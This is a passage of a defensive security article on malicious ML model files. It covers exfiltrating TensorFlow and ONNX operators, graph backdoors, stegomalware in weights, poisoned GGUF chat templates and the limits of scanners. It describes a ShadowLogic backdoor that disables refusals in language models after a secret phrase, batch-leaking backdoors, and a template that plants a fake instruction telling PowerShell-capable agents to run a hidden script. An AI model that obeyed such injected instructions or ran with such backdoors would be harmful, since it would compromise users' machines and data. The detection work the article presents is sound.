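| `PrintV2` | Prints messages | Adds text to a file |
| `DebugIdentity` | Helps developers examine a tensor | Sends data to another computer |
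| `RpcClient`, `RpcCall` | Share work between computers | Exchange data with an attacker's server |

Nabeel and Starov also wrote two demonstrations, both hidden in a simple linear regression. One sends a private file to a server when the user requests a prediction, and the other downloads a program and arranges for it to run later. But the printed code is weak evidence because it relies on `tf.py_function`. This function calls Python code that TensorFlow doesn't store in a SavedModel, so the model would probably stop with an error on another computer.

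Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *My model is malware to you*. They found 1,083 functions that TensorFlow 2.15.0 can store in a model, and used 20 of them to build four attacks. These leak a file, reveal the computer's network address, run code and give the attacker a command line. Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and the scanner ModelScan detected none of the attacks. Digregorio and colleagues later ran the same attacks and found that they act during inference, not loading.

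Nabeel and Starov propose detecting such models by giving the graph to a language model after an ordinary scan. The language model identifies operators that can use files or the network. It then looks for suspicious sequences, such as listing a folder, reading a file and sending data, and gives a verdict and explains it. Nabeel and Starov report no detection rate or test set, so there is no evidence yet of how well this works.

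Simply searching for operator names has a known weakness. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran two scanners on the four attacks by Zhu and colleagues. ModelScan flagged two and another scanner, ModelAudit, flagged all four, but both gave the same warnings for harmless models with the same operators. The paths and addresses that the operators use are more informative. This script lists the operators and the stored text without loading the model:

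```python
import sys
from tensorflow.core.protobuf import saved_model_pb2

model = saved_model_pb2.SavedModel()
with open(sys.argv[1], "rb") as f:
    model.ParseFromString(f.read())

operators, texts = set(), set()
for part in model.meta_graphs:
    nodes = list(part.graph_def.node)
    for function in part.graph_def.library.function:
        nodes.extend(function.node_def)
    for node in nodes:
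        operators.add(node.op)
        for value in node.attr.values():
            texts.update([value.s, *value.list.s, *value.tensor.string_val])

print(*sorted(operators), sep="\n")
print(*sorted(texts), sep="\n")
```

`SaveV2`, `RestoreV2` and `MergeV2Checkpoints` are normal because they handle the weights. The recipient should refuse a model with network operators, or with file operators that have no clear purpose. A list without any of these doesn't prove the model is safe, since a graph can assemble a path from harmless-looking pieces while it runs. Even then, the recipient should run a stranger's SavedModel in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. TensorFlow's security policy recommends sandboxing because there are currently "no good ways to detect malicious models".

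### A hidden rule made of harmless operators

The layer with two inputs and one output shows how an attacker can hide a rule in an ONNX graph. The attacker adds two standard nodes to the existing `MatMul` and `Add`:

- `Equal` compares the first input with a stored constant, 7.25, and outputs true or false.
- `Where` outputs 100 if the comparison is true, and the layer's normal result otherwise.

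With inputs of 1 and 2, the model still gives 1.2247. With inputs of 7.25 and 2, the original layer would give

0.6533 × 7.25 + 0.3413 × 2 − 0.1112 = 5.3078,

but the altered model gives 100. If a bank used this number to approve payments, anyone who knew the trigger could get a payment approved. The weights are unchanged, the file refers to no other files, and a test reveals the rule only if it happens to include 7.25.

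Looking for `Where` nodes isn't enough to find such rules, because ordinary arithmetic can do the same job. If *y* is the normal result and *t* is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, then

*y* + *t* × (100 − *y*)

also gives 100 with the trigger and *y* without it.

Researchers at HiddenLayer call this technique ShadowLogic. In *ShadowLogic*, Wickens, Schulz and Bonner (2024) first demonstrated it on image models. They altered ResNet, which names the object in a picture, so that it answered "tench", a kind of fish, whenever the image contained pure red pixels. They also altered YOLO, which locates objects in video, so that it no longer reported a person if it also detected a cup. An intruder could trigger that rule by carrying a cup, without access to the video.

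A later paper by Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), also titled *ShadowLogic*, applied the technique to two small language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. Both normally refuse harmful requests. The researchers ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts through each model and compared the average internal values for the two sets. The difference gave them a vector, a list of numbers that makes the model less likely to refuse when the graph applies it to those values. They stored this vector in the graph with a rule that applies it only after a secret phrase appears in the prompt.

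In tests on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama. Responses took 1.2% longer, about 5 milliseconds, so users would be unlikely to notice. The main danger is to organisations that offer such a model to the public and rely on its refusals.

The paper is less clear about how hard the rule is to find. Its introduction describes disguising the condition as a matrix multiplication, but the method section describes explicit `If` nodes, which a reviewer could search for.

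Training the model further does not reliably remove a hidden rule. Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, made a small image classifier miss people whenever a red square appeared in the corner. The rule worked on every test image before and after further training on clean data, and it survived conversion to ONNX and to NVIDIA's TensorRT format. They also trained the same behaviour into another copy through its data. Further training reduced the attack's success rate on that copy from 74% to 36%. The unaltered classifier also missed 36% of people in images with the square, so the further training had in effect removed the behaviour.

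These are all laboratory demonstrations. Protect AI's scanner has flagged public models, including `SoccerTwos.onnx`, for suspicious branches. But *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger those branches.

### Leaks between users in the same batch

Online services often process several users' requests together to make better use of their hardware. The server puts the inputs into one array, called a batch, with a row for each user. It then runs the model once and returns each user's row of the result. ONNX does not keep the rows separate, so standard operators such as `Gather` and `ScatterND` can copy data from one user's row to another's.

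Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, built hidden rules that use this. An attacker activates them by starting a prompt with a secret phrase. The researchers demonstrated three attacks:

- "Get" copies another user's answer into the attacker's row.
- "Set" replaces another user's answer with the attacker's.
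- "Steer" changes the model's internal values to influence an answer, for example to make the model repeat the user's question.

Once triggered, the first two always work, but the third is less predictable. In tests on three language models, the altered models repeated the question in 88% to 100% of cases when the researchers chose the most suitable layer, compared with 5% to 8% for the unaltered models.

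The attacker can't choose whose request ends up in the same batch, so targeting a particular person is difficult. Collecting whatever other users happen to receive is much easier. Someone who runs the model alone is not exposed, because the batch contains nobody else's data. Monitoring the computer for unusual file or network access would not reveal the leak, because the stolen data leaves as an ordinary answer.

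### Proving that users' data stays separate

Küchler and colleagues also developed a defence, the Batch Isolation Checker, which analyses an ONNX graph before anyone puts it into service. It tracks which users could have influenced each number:

1. The checker gives each user a numbered label and attaches it to every element of that user's input. Weights get a neutral label. It also records which label each part of the output should have.
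2. It passes the labels through the graph, with a rule for each operator. `Relu`, which changes elements one at a time, leaves their labels as they are. `Add` combines the labels of the two elements it adds, and `MatMul` combines those of all elements that contribute to a result. `Reshape` moves the labels along with the elements.
3. It compares the labels on the output with the expected ones. If each user's part has only that user's label, their data cannot have mixed. Any other user's label means a possible leak.

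Storing every combination of users for every element would take too much memory, so the checker stores only the lowest and highest user label for each element. An element that depends only on user 3 has the pair (3, 3). Combining it with data from user 5 gives (3, 5), and the two different numbers mean that the element mixes data from more than one user. Later operators can only lower the first number or raise the second, so a mixed element can never be mistaken for an unmixed one.

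Suppose two people use the small layer in the same batch. `MatMul` combines the elements within each row, so the results have the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2). The bias is neutral, so the pairs stay the same and the graph passes. If the graph also divided every result by the largest in the batch, both rows would have the pair (1, 2), and the graph would fail.

The researchers ran the checker on 1,680 ONNX files from 519 Hugging Face repositories:

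| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved free of leaks between users | 361 | 21% |
| Leak found | 269 | 16% |
| Neither result | 1,050 | 63% |

The leaks came from the standard operator `DynamicQuantizeLinear`, and the researchers think they were unintentional. The operator rounds numbers to eight bits to save computing time, and it chooses the rounding steps from the smallest and largest values in the whole array. When requests are processed together, one user's extreme value can therefore slightly change another user's result. This would probably be hard to exploit, but a service that needs strict separation between users can choose a version of the model without this operator or process one request at a time.

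A file could fall into the third group if it failed ONNX's own model checker, if the analysis could not determine the size of every tensor, if the model did not process inputs in batches, or if it contained an operator for which the checker had no rule. The 63% therefore mostly reflects the limits of the method and is not evidence of danger.

A proof covers only the input sizes tested, so it could miss a hidden rule that activates only at a different size. A service has to repeat the analysis for every size it uses, which is practical because even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes. The proof also covers only the separation of users, so the toy rule with the trigger 7.25 would pass because it changes a user's result using only that user's own input.

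### Comparing the graph with a known one

A reviewer can check a small model for hidden rules by eye. Palo Alto Networks recommends Netron, a program that displays a model's graph as a diagram, and says the typical sign is a second path from input to output. Ring and Divyanshu's altered classifier fits this description. The original graph is a single chain, while the altered one has extra branches that examine the image's three colour channels and rejoin the chain near the output.

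It is easier to spot additions with a trustworthy version of the same model for comparison. The best reference is an ONNX file from the original publisher, or one that the recipient has exported from the publisher's weights and code. This script compares the number of operators of each type, using the imports and the `parts` function from the ONNX inspection script:

```python
from collections import Counter

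def count(path):
    model = onnx.load(path, load_external_data=False)
    return Counter(p.op_type for p in parts(model)
                   if isinstance(p, NodeProto))

received, known = count("received.onnx"), count("known.onnx")
print("extra:", received - known)
print("missing:", known - received)
```

For the altered layer, it reports one extra `Equal` and one extra `Where`. The reviewer should then find each extra node in the diagram and work out what it does. The most suspicious nodes are comparisons with an unexplained constant, selections close to the output, and operators that copy data between rows of a batch. Even if the counts match, the reviewer should compare the connections and constants, because an attacker can rewire existing nodes without adding any.

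Schulz and colleagues recommend a hash of the complete graph, which detects any change, and a public registry of hashes for verified models. This works well for exact copies, but a different version of the export program can also change the graph, and quantising a model usually adds many nodes. Küchler and colleagues consider the main risk to be models that third parties have converted or adapted, which are also the least likely to match a reference. If the recipient can export an equivalent model from the original, using that export is safer than investigating the differences.

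Manual review is impractical for large models. Gemma-2B, one of the language models that Küchler and colleagues altered, has more than 4,000 operators. Their "get" and "set" attacks together add 19 operators and 8 KB to the 5.7 GB file. Language models also use comparisons and selections for legitimate purposes, such as ignoring empty positions in a text. Childress and colleagues cite a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added section of a graph. They also warn that an attacker can spread a rule over many layers so that no single part looks suspicious.

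A comparison is also only as reliable as its reference. If a compromised export program produced both files, they may contain the same hidden rule. And if an attacker planted the behaviour through training, the graph doesn't change. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that for a large class of networks, someone who trains a model can hide such behaviour so well that even a reviewer with all the weights cannot reliably tell the model from one without a backdoor.

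## Data hidden in weights and in unread bytes

A model file can also carry data that has no effect on the model's answers, such as a complete Windows program stored after the weights. Loaders skip this data or treat it as ordinary numbers, so it does nothing until something else extracts and runs it. That could be a script or pickle that comes with the model, malware already on the recipient's computer, or a command that the user runs without understanding it.

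### Space that no loader reads

A GGUF file starts with a signature, a version number and two counts. According to *What's Actually Inside a GGUF File?*, metadata entries come next, followed by a table of tensors and then the tensor data. The table gives each tensor's name, shape, number type and position. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the byte ranges the table points to. An attacker can therefore append a whole program after the last tensor, and the model loads and answers as before.

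Data can also be hidden in the gaps between tensors. Each tensor starts at a multiple of a fixed number of bytes, normally 32, so the gaps should be at most 31 bytes long. But a metadata entry called `general.alignment` can set a larger number. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) reports a laboratory test that widened a gap to several megabytes this way. In another test, appending a zip archive to a GGUF file produced a file that llama.cpp could load as a model and Python could load as a code package. The metadata can hold hidden data too, because a text entry can be almost any length.

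Other formats have similar spaces. The zip checks already reject large gaps and surplus bytes, and the HDF5 script rejects files with a user block. In an ONNX model with external data, loaders read only the parts of the weights file that tensors refer to. Protobuf parsers also skip fields whose numbers they don't recognise. The Safetensors loader is stricter and rejects a file that the declared tensors don't fill exactly.

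### Chat templates

A language model continues a piece of text, so a chat program has to combine the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into a single text, with markers that show who wrote what. The markers differ between models, as the examples in NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* show. A chat template is a small program, written in the template language Jinja2, that builds this text. GGUF stores it in the metadata under `tokenizer.chat_template`, and Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* found that nearly all GGUF models have one.

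A template can contain conditions and fixed sentences, so it can add instructions to the conversation. The user never sees these instructions because the chat window shows only the messages. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described this danger in July 2025. Düzgün also cites a 2026 study by Fogel and colleagues, who tested such templates on 18 models and four programs that run models. Some of their templates did nothing until a trigger phrase appeared.

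Most C++ programs run chat templates in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system. A Python program that runs them outside a sandbox may let a template execute code, according to a project description on Ecosyste.ms. Storing the weights in a safer format doesn't remove the danger of hidden instructions. Düzgün points out that safetensors and PyTorch models also come with chat templates, stored next to the weights in files such as `chat_template.jinja` or `tokenizer_config.json`.

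### The November 2026 attack on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Of these, 226,310 contained GGUF files, which held 572,184 chat templates in total. The scanner analysed the templates without running them and downloaded only the header and the end of each file. After Düzgün excluded security tests and research samples by hand, five malicious repositories from two accounts remained. Together they had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

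An account called Mir2k had published two of them, both "uncensored" models, which someone has altered to refuse fewer requests. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the attack proceeded as follows:

1. On 22 November, the account created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and had the names of models that people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B.
2. By 24 November, it had uploaded the two models. Each had an 11.47 MB Windows trojan after the last tensor, but the chat templates were still harmless.
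3. On 26 November, it replaced both templates. The new ones told the model to begin every reply with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language.
4. If the user ran that line, it found the model file on the disk, extracted the trojan and started it. The first version looked only in a fixed place in the Downloads folder. A second version, uploaded the same day, searched the user's whole profile.

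In one model, about half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, the attacker compressed the trojan, which removed the byte sequences that antivirus programs use to recognise a Windows program. Once running, the trojan could steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes and webcam images, and mine cryptocurrency.

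Pinning a commit would have given only partial protection, because someone who pinned one of the first uploads would have kept the harmless template but also the trojan.

The other account, timdedid, published three copies of one small model with no program inside. When the user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody knows what it did.

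Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün notes in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of infected computers is unknown and may be far smaller, because the trojan needed a Windows user who ran the command, and the fake instruction needed an agent with permission to run PowerShell. The download total was 1,502 when Düzgün scanned the site, so probably many copies of the Mir2k models still had the harmless template. In May 2026, HiddenLayer reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) that someone had probably inflated the count for a malicious repository with over 200,000 downloads in a day.

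The finding comes from one researcher's scan, and Local Model Watch found no official confirmation from Hugging Face. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed parts of it independently. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. A copy of the timdedid model was still available from Ollama, another source of models, and its SHA-256 hash matched the one Düzgün had published. The scan may have missed other repositories, because checking headers and file endings can't find anything inside the weights.

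Anyone who ran one of the Mir2k models on Windows should look for the folder `%APPDATA%\ollie` and the file `%TEMP%\d.exe`. If either exists, the computer is compromised, and the user should change passwords from a different computer. KIberblick warns that finding neither does not rule out a compromise.

### Checking where the data should end

The tensor table makes the Mir2k trick easy to detect. Suppose the data section of a GGUF file starts at byte 6,000,000. The last tensor starts 4,000,000,000 bytes into that section and has 4,096 by 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, or 33,554,432 bytes. The data should therefore end at

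6,000,000 + 4,000,000,000 + 33,554,432 = 4,039,554,432 bytes.

If the file is 4,051,024,432 bytes long, it contains 11,470,000 bytes that no loader reads, enough to hold the November trojan. Up to 31 extra zero bytes are normal, because many programs also pad the last tensor.

This script does the calculation for every tensor and then prints the metadata. It uses the `gguf` package from llama.cpp's developers (`pip install gguf`).

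```python
import os, sys
from gguf import GGUFReader

def need(ok, problem):
    if not ok:
        sys.exit("refuse: " + problem)

path = sys.argv[1]
reader = GGUFReader(path)
need(reader.alignment <= 64, "unusual alignment")

ranges = sorted((int(t.data_offset), int(t.n_bytes)) for t in reader.tensors)
ranges.append((os.path.getsize(path), 0))  # the end of the file
end = int(reader.data_offset)
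for start, length in ranges:
    need(start >= end, "overlapping tensors")
    need(start - end < reader.alignment and not reader.data[end:start].any(),
         f"{start - end:,} unread bytes at position {end:,}")
    end = start + length

for name, field in reader.fields.items():
    value = field.contents()
    if isinstance(value, str):
        print(repr(name), len(value), "characters")
        for line in value.splitlines():
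            print("   ", repr(line))
    else:
        print(repr(name), len(value) if isinstance(value, list) else value)
```

The recipient should read every text entry, especially the chat template. Templates for models that can use tools are often long, but their fixed text should only describe roles, tools and formats. A command, a web address, or a condition that checks the user's message for particular words is a reason to refuse the file. Long runs of random-looking letters and digits also need an explanation.

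Comparing the template with the one from the model's original publisher is quicker. PyPI's *ggufdoctor* describes a tool that runs a template on a fixed set of conversations and reports the text that reaches the model, including any differences from the original model's. This works well for instructions that are always present, like those in the Mir2k templates. It misses instructions that appear only after a trigger, unless one of the sample conversations contains that trigger, so the recipient still has to read the template's source.

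### Rewriting the file

A recipient who wants to use a model despite some unexplained bytes can write a new file that contains only the listed tensors and chosen metadata. The page for the same package, *gguf-py*, lists a script that copies a GGUF file and changes or removes metadata on the way. The first command below uses it to leave out the chat template, and the second runs the copy with a template that the recipient has reviewed:

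```
gguf-new-metadata --remove-metadata tokenizer.chat_template model.gguf clean.gguf
llama-cli -m clean.gguf --jinja --chat-template-file reviewed.jinja
```

The copy has no extra bytes after the last tensor, and its gaps contain only zeros. Other metadata entries remain unless the user removes them by name. The copy has a different SHA-256 hash, which the recipient should record, and the publisher's signature no longer matches.

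Düzgün released gguf-radar, a tool that finds suspicious templates and hidden bytes and rebuilds the file without them. It has existed only since 27 November 2026, and KIberblick advises reading its code before running it in isolation.

If the unread bytes turn out to be a program, the recipient should discard the model rather than clean it. Whoever hid the program could also have altered the weights, and rewriting the file copies every tensor unchanged.

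Data can be hidden inside the tensors without changing the value of any weight. The Q8_0 format, a common way of rounding weights to eight bits, stores each small block of weights as whole numbers and a shared multiplier. If the multiplier is zero, every weight in the block is zero whatever the whole numbers are, so they can hold hidden data. Local Model Watch lists such blocks among the places where a laboratory test hid data. A clean-up program can safely set these whole numbers to zero, but an ordinary copy leaves them unchanged.

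### The low bits of the weights

A float32 weight has 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the scale (the exponent) and 23 for the digits (the mantissa). The lowest mantissa bits barely affect the weight's value. In the small layer with two inputs and one output, changing the lowest bit of the weight 0.6533 alters it by about 0.00000006. An attacker can replace the low bits of many weights with the bits of a program, which a short script can later extract.

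Using a single bit per weight, a model with 7 billion weights can hold

7,000,000,000 ÷ 8 = 875,000,000 bytes,

or 875 MB. If its weights take up two bytes each, this is a sixteenth of the file. Such models have fewer bits to spare, though. In bfloat16, a common two-byte type, the lowest bit of 0.6533 is worth about 0.004.

StegoNet demonstrated this idea in 2020, although Düzgün traces the technique back to EvilModel, which Wang, Liu and Cui published in 2021. EvilModel hid up to 36.9 MB of malware in AlexNet, an image classifier, with little loss of accuracy.

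Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *GrayShield*, tested how to destroy such data. They hid two real pieces of malware, a 134 KB script and a 9 MB program, in two text models and two image models with 86 to 125 million weights each. They could extract practically every bit again. They then applied seven clean-up methods and counted how many of the hidden bits were still correct:

| Clean-up method | Hidden bits still correct |
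|---|---|
| GrayShield: overwrite the lowest 19 bits with a varying pattern | 50% |
| Overwrite the same bits with one fixed pattern | 50% |
| Round the weights to eight bits | 50% |
| Train the model further on 256 examples | 55% |
| Add random noise to the weights | 69% |
| Alter selected weights | 90% |
| Flip random bits | 97% |

A result of 50% correct bits means the hidden data is completely destroyed, because random guessing would do as well. The weaker methods leave enough correct bits for an attacker who plans ahead to recover the data. For example, when the researchers stored every hidden bit five times, random flips left 99.8% of the bits correct. Repetition and error-correcting codes did not help against GrayShield, because the overwritten bits no longer depend on the hidden data.

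GrayShield changed the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point, though each test used only 512 examples, too few to detect very small losses. GrayShield and the fixed pattern erase the hidden data equally well, and neither needs a secret key, but GrayShield changes the overall distribution of the weights about 25 times less.

The tests covered only small float32 models, whereas most large language models use two-byte or smaller numbers. The method leaves data in the higher bits unchanged. The researchers argue that an attacker who uses more than the lowest 19 bits changes the model noticeably, but the largest loss of accuracy they measured at any depth was 0.78 points, which few users would notice.

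### The order of the neurons

Data can also be hidden in a model without changing any of its numbers, by reordering the neurons, which are the small units in each layer. If someone swaps two neurons in the same middle layer, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, the network adds up the same values in a different order and gives the same answer.

Three neurons A, B and C can stand in six orders, so the choice of order can represent a number from 0 to 5. With *n* neurons there are *n*! orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), which can hold log₂(*n*!) bits. For 4,096 neurons,

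log₂(4096!) ≈ 43,250 bits,

or about 5.4 kB. The extraction program doesn't need the original model. It sorts the neurons by a fixed rule, such as the size of their weights, and compares the sorted order with the order in the file.

Wood and Stringer (2026) call this technique PermaNet in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*. They calculated that the language model Mistral 7B has room for about 714 kB of hidden data, most of it in its 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. That is too little for the November trojan but enough for many smaller programs. They tested the calculation with an animated GIF, not malware, padded to fill the whole capacity, and recovered it perfectly from a safetensors file. Even a strict container with no unread bytes can therefore carry hidden data.

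In exact arithmetic, the reordered model would produce the same outputs as the original, but computers round each intermediate sum, so the order matters slightly. On 500 test sentences, the altered Mistral and the original agreed on the most likely next word or word fragment in 98.7% of positions. A version of the original rounded to eight bits agreed with it in 98.4% of positions, but was closer to it on other measures. Wood and Stringer confirmed that rounding caused the differences by testing a smaller model, TinyLlama, where they nearly vanished in float32. They measured agreement between models, not performance on tasks, but a change this small is unlikely to matter to users.

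The same property provides the defence. Wood and Stringer shuffled the neurons at random, so that none kept its old position, and could no longer recover the GIF. Agreement with the original model remained at 98.75%. Shuffling also disrupts data hidden in the low bits, because the extraction program looks for each piece in the wrong place. In tests on TinyLlama, shuffling defeated three older hiding techniques every time. An earlier shuffling tool, NeuPerm, never removed data from the table that turns words into numbers, because it left that table in its original order.

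Detection is much less promising because, if the attacker sorts the neurons by a secret rule, an order that carries data looks exactly like any other. Comparing the weights with the original publisher's would reveal the change, but a recipient who has the original weights can use those instead.

### Which clean-up removes what

| Hiding place | Rewriting from the tensors | Overwriting low bits | Shuffling neurons |
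|---|---|---|---|
| After the last tensor, or in gaps | Removes it | No effect | No effect |
| Metadata and chat template | Removes only the entries the user leaves out | No effect | No effect |
| Blocks with a zero multiplier | No effect | Not tested | Not tested |
| Low bits of the weights | No effect | Removes it, up to the chosen depth | Removed it in all tests |
| Order of the neurons | No effect | Not tested | Removed it in the test |

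Overwriting or shuffling the weights destroys all the hidden data only if the new file contains nothing else from the old one, so the file has to be rewritten first. Wood and Stringer expect that rounding the weights would also destroy a PermaNet message, but they did not test this, and they think an attacker could design a more robust version. Their shuffling program depends on the model's architecture, so a new type of model needs new code.

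For most recipients, rewriting the file and supplying a reviewed template is enough. Data hidden in the weights does nothing unless someone runs a program to extract it, and refusing all code from the sender removes the most likely source of such a program. Cleaning the weights makes more sense for a company that passes models on to others, because it can't control what else they will run.

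## What automatic scanners detect and miss

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows the results next to each file. Recipients can also run some of these scanners themselves. A scan is quick and requires no knowledge of pickles or Protobuf. In tests, however, scanners have passed malicious files and flagged many harmless ones, so the result alone does not reliably show whether a file is safe to load.

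### Three designs

Static scanners examine a file without loading it. For a pickle, they list the imports, as the script for PyTorch archives does, and compare them with a fixed list. Picklescan uses a denylist of imports and calls, according to JFrog's *Unveiling 3 zero day vulnerabilities in PickleScan*. ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, also uses a denylist but covers more formats. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* lists pickle, `.h5` and SavedModel.

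Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, keeps an allowlist of trusted machine learning imports and flags any other import. According to Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), users can add imports they have checked, and the company keeps extending the list to reduce false alarms.

Antivirus programs look for malware signatures, which are byte patterns from malicious programs that someone has already analysed. ClamAV is a free antivirus program from Cisco, and VirusTotal is a service that passes each file to dozens of antivirus engines. Both can recognise a known trojan inside a model file, but a pickle can do damage with a one-line command that matches no known pattern. *ShadowPickle* gives an example in which only one of VirusTotal's 77 engines flagged a malicious test model that was already public. Cisco has extended ClamAV to look for dangerous pickles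 in `.pt` and `.pkl` files.

Dynamic scanners load the model in an isolated environment and record its effects on the computer, such as opened files and network connections. They can detect an attack without knowing how the sender encoded it in the file. However, any malicious code runs during the scan, and the scanner can report only what happens then.

### The scanners built into Hugging Face

In July 2026, *ShadowPickle* listed five scanners in use on Hugging Face: picklescan, ClamAV, VirusTotal, JFrog's scanner and Protect AI's Guardian. VirusTotal is the newest of these and announced its collaboration with Hugging Face in October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025). Guardian is a commercial product based on ModelScan, according to Business Wire. Palo Alto Networks now owns Protect AI. Fickling is not on the list, so recipients have to run it themselves.

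According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, each new commit triggers a malware scan. A file without a badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. If the scanners disagree, Hugging Face uses the most severe result as the file's overall label.

### A test with eleven files

Digregorio and colleagues tested all of these scanners except VirusTotal with the flaws they had found in Keras and skops. With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded a working, undisguised attack for each flaw several weeks after the flaws became public. For comparison, they added Keras models with a malicious Lambda layer, a harmless one, or none.

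| File | Malicious? | Protect AI | JFrog | Hugging Face's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `.keras` that calls a function outside Keras (CVE-2025-1550) | Yes | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| `.keras` that switches safe mode off (CVE-2025-9906) | Yes | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| `.keras` with a malicious Lambda layer | Yes | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.h5` with a malicious Lambda layer (CVE-2025-9905) | Yes | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
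| `.skops` with a misleading `MethodNode` (CVE-2025-54413) | Yes | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| `.skops` with a misleading `OperatorFuncNode` (CVE-2025-54412) | Yes | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Pickle with the extension `.skops` (CVE-2025-54886) | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.keras` and `.h5` with a harmless Lambda layer (two files) | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.keras` and `.h5` without a Lambda layer (two files) | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |

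ClamAV reported no issue for any of the 11 files, and picklescan reported "not a pickle" for all of them. One of the files was a renamed pickle, which picklescan missed because it relied on the file extension. Protect AI and JFrog detected the pickle despite its name.

Hugging Face labelled the two real `.skops` attacks "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. JFrog's result, "not a model", at least hints that the format was unsupported, but Protect AI returned "No issue", the same result it gives for a file it has examined and found harmless. Hugging Face introduced skops in 2022 as a secure way to share models, so users could easily assume that its scanners supported the format.

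The scanners also did poorly on Lambda layers. Protect AI flagged both harmless layers as suspicious and passed the malicious one in the `.keras` file. JFrog caught both malicious layers but also marked the harmless ones unsafe, wrongly reporting that they contained malicious code. This test does not support JFrog's (2025) claim that its scanner can decompile the code in a Lambda layer and tell whether it is malicious.

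After CVE-2025-1550 was published, Protect AI added rules that covered the flaw and then recognised the attack that exploits it. JFrog still missed the attack several weeks after disclosure. A scanner that depends on such rules offers little protection against a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

Eleven files are too few for reliable error rates, and the companies may have improved their scanners since the test. But the test shows that a "Safe" label can appear on a file that no scanner has successfully analyzed.

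### How malicious files get through

Attackers can get past a denylist by using a function that is not on it. JFrog describes a public model, `zpbrent/transfo-xl`, whose pickle used a function from Hugging Face's Transformers library. When the pickle was loaded, this function fetched a second model, which contained the malicious code. Hugging Face had marked the first model as safe because its only unusual import came from a respected library.

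Scanners and loaders may also treat a damaged pickle differently, as they can a zip archive. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports on two malicious PyTorch models that the security company ReversingLabs found on the hub. Picklescan had missed them, probably because of an unusual compression format. ReversingLabs also found that picklescan checks whether a pickle is valid before looking for dangerous content. Python carries out each instruction as it reads it, so if the damage comes after the malicious code, that code runs before Python stops with an error.

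A failed scan can look like a clean one. OSV's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026) shows picklescan's output for a malicious file that the scanner could not read. The output is an error message followed by a summary that lists 0 scanned files and "Infected files: 0". A person in a hurry or a badly written script may check only the number of infected files. Cisco found that malformed pickles could crash its own scanner too, and changed the program to continue after unexpected input.

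Sometimes the malicious code is outside the weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a campaign on 24 November 2026 that used fake models to steal passwords and keys. One method was a `config.json` that pointed to the attacker's Python files, which ran if the user loaded the model with `trust_remote_code=True`. One of the campaign's 13 repositories had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 the same day, and JFrog, which discovered the campaign, found no sign of real victims.

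New attacks on pickle files continue to appear, and *ShadowPickle* measured an evasion rate of 63% for one of them across ten scanners.

### Watching a model run

A dynamic scanner does not need a rule for each new trick, provided that it knows what normal loading looks like. This is the idea behind MOAT, which Digregorio and colleagues presented in June 2026. They argue that ordinary programs behave too differently for a single list of normal actions, but that models are more predictable, because a framework such as PyTorch does much the same few things whichever model it loads. Their Linux version, RE-MOAT, works as follows:

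1. It starts the framework and completes all preparations, such as importing libraries, so that these do not appear in the record.
2. It sends a signal just before it calls the loader and another just after. Between the two, it intercepts every system call, which is a request from the program to the operating system, for example to open a file.
3. It translates each system call into an action that includes the context. Reading `model.pt` and reading `/etc/passwd` therefore count as different actions.
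4. It compares the actions with an allowlist for that framework and phase, and reports any that are not on it. Inference has its own allowlist.

The researchers built the allowlists from 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. They checked each new entry by hand to make sure an attacker could not misuse it. The lists have only 4 to 21 entries each, which supports the researchers' claim that normal behaviour is predictable.

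RE-MOAT detected all 31 attacks in the first test, including the four by Zhu and colleagues that act during inference, although it had no rules for any of the flaws involved. While developing it, the researchers also noticed that Keras's `TFSMLayer` loaded external models even in safe mode, before that flaw became public.

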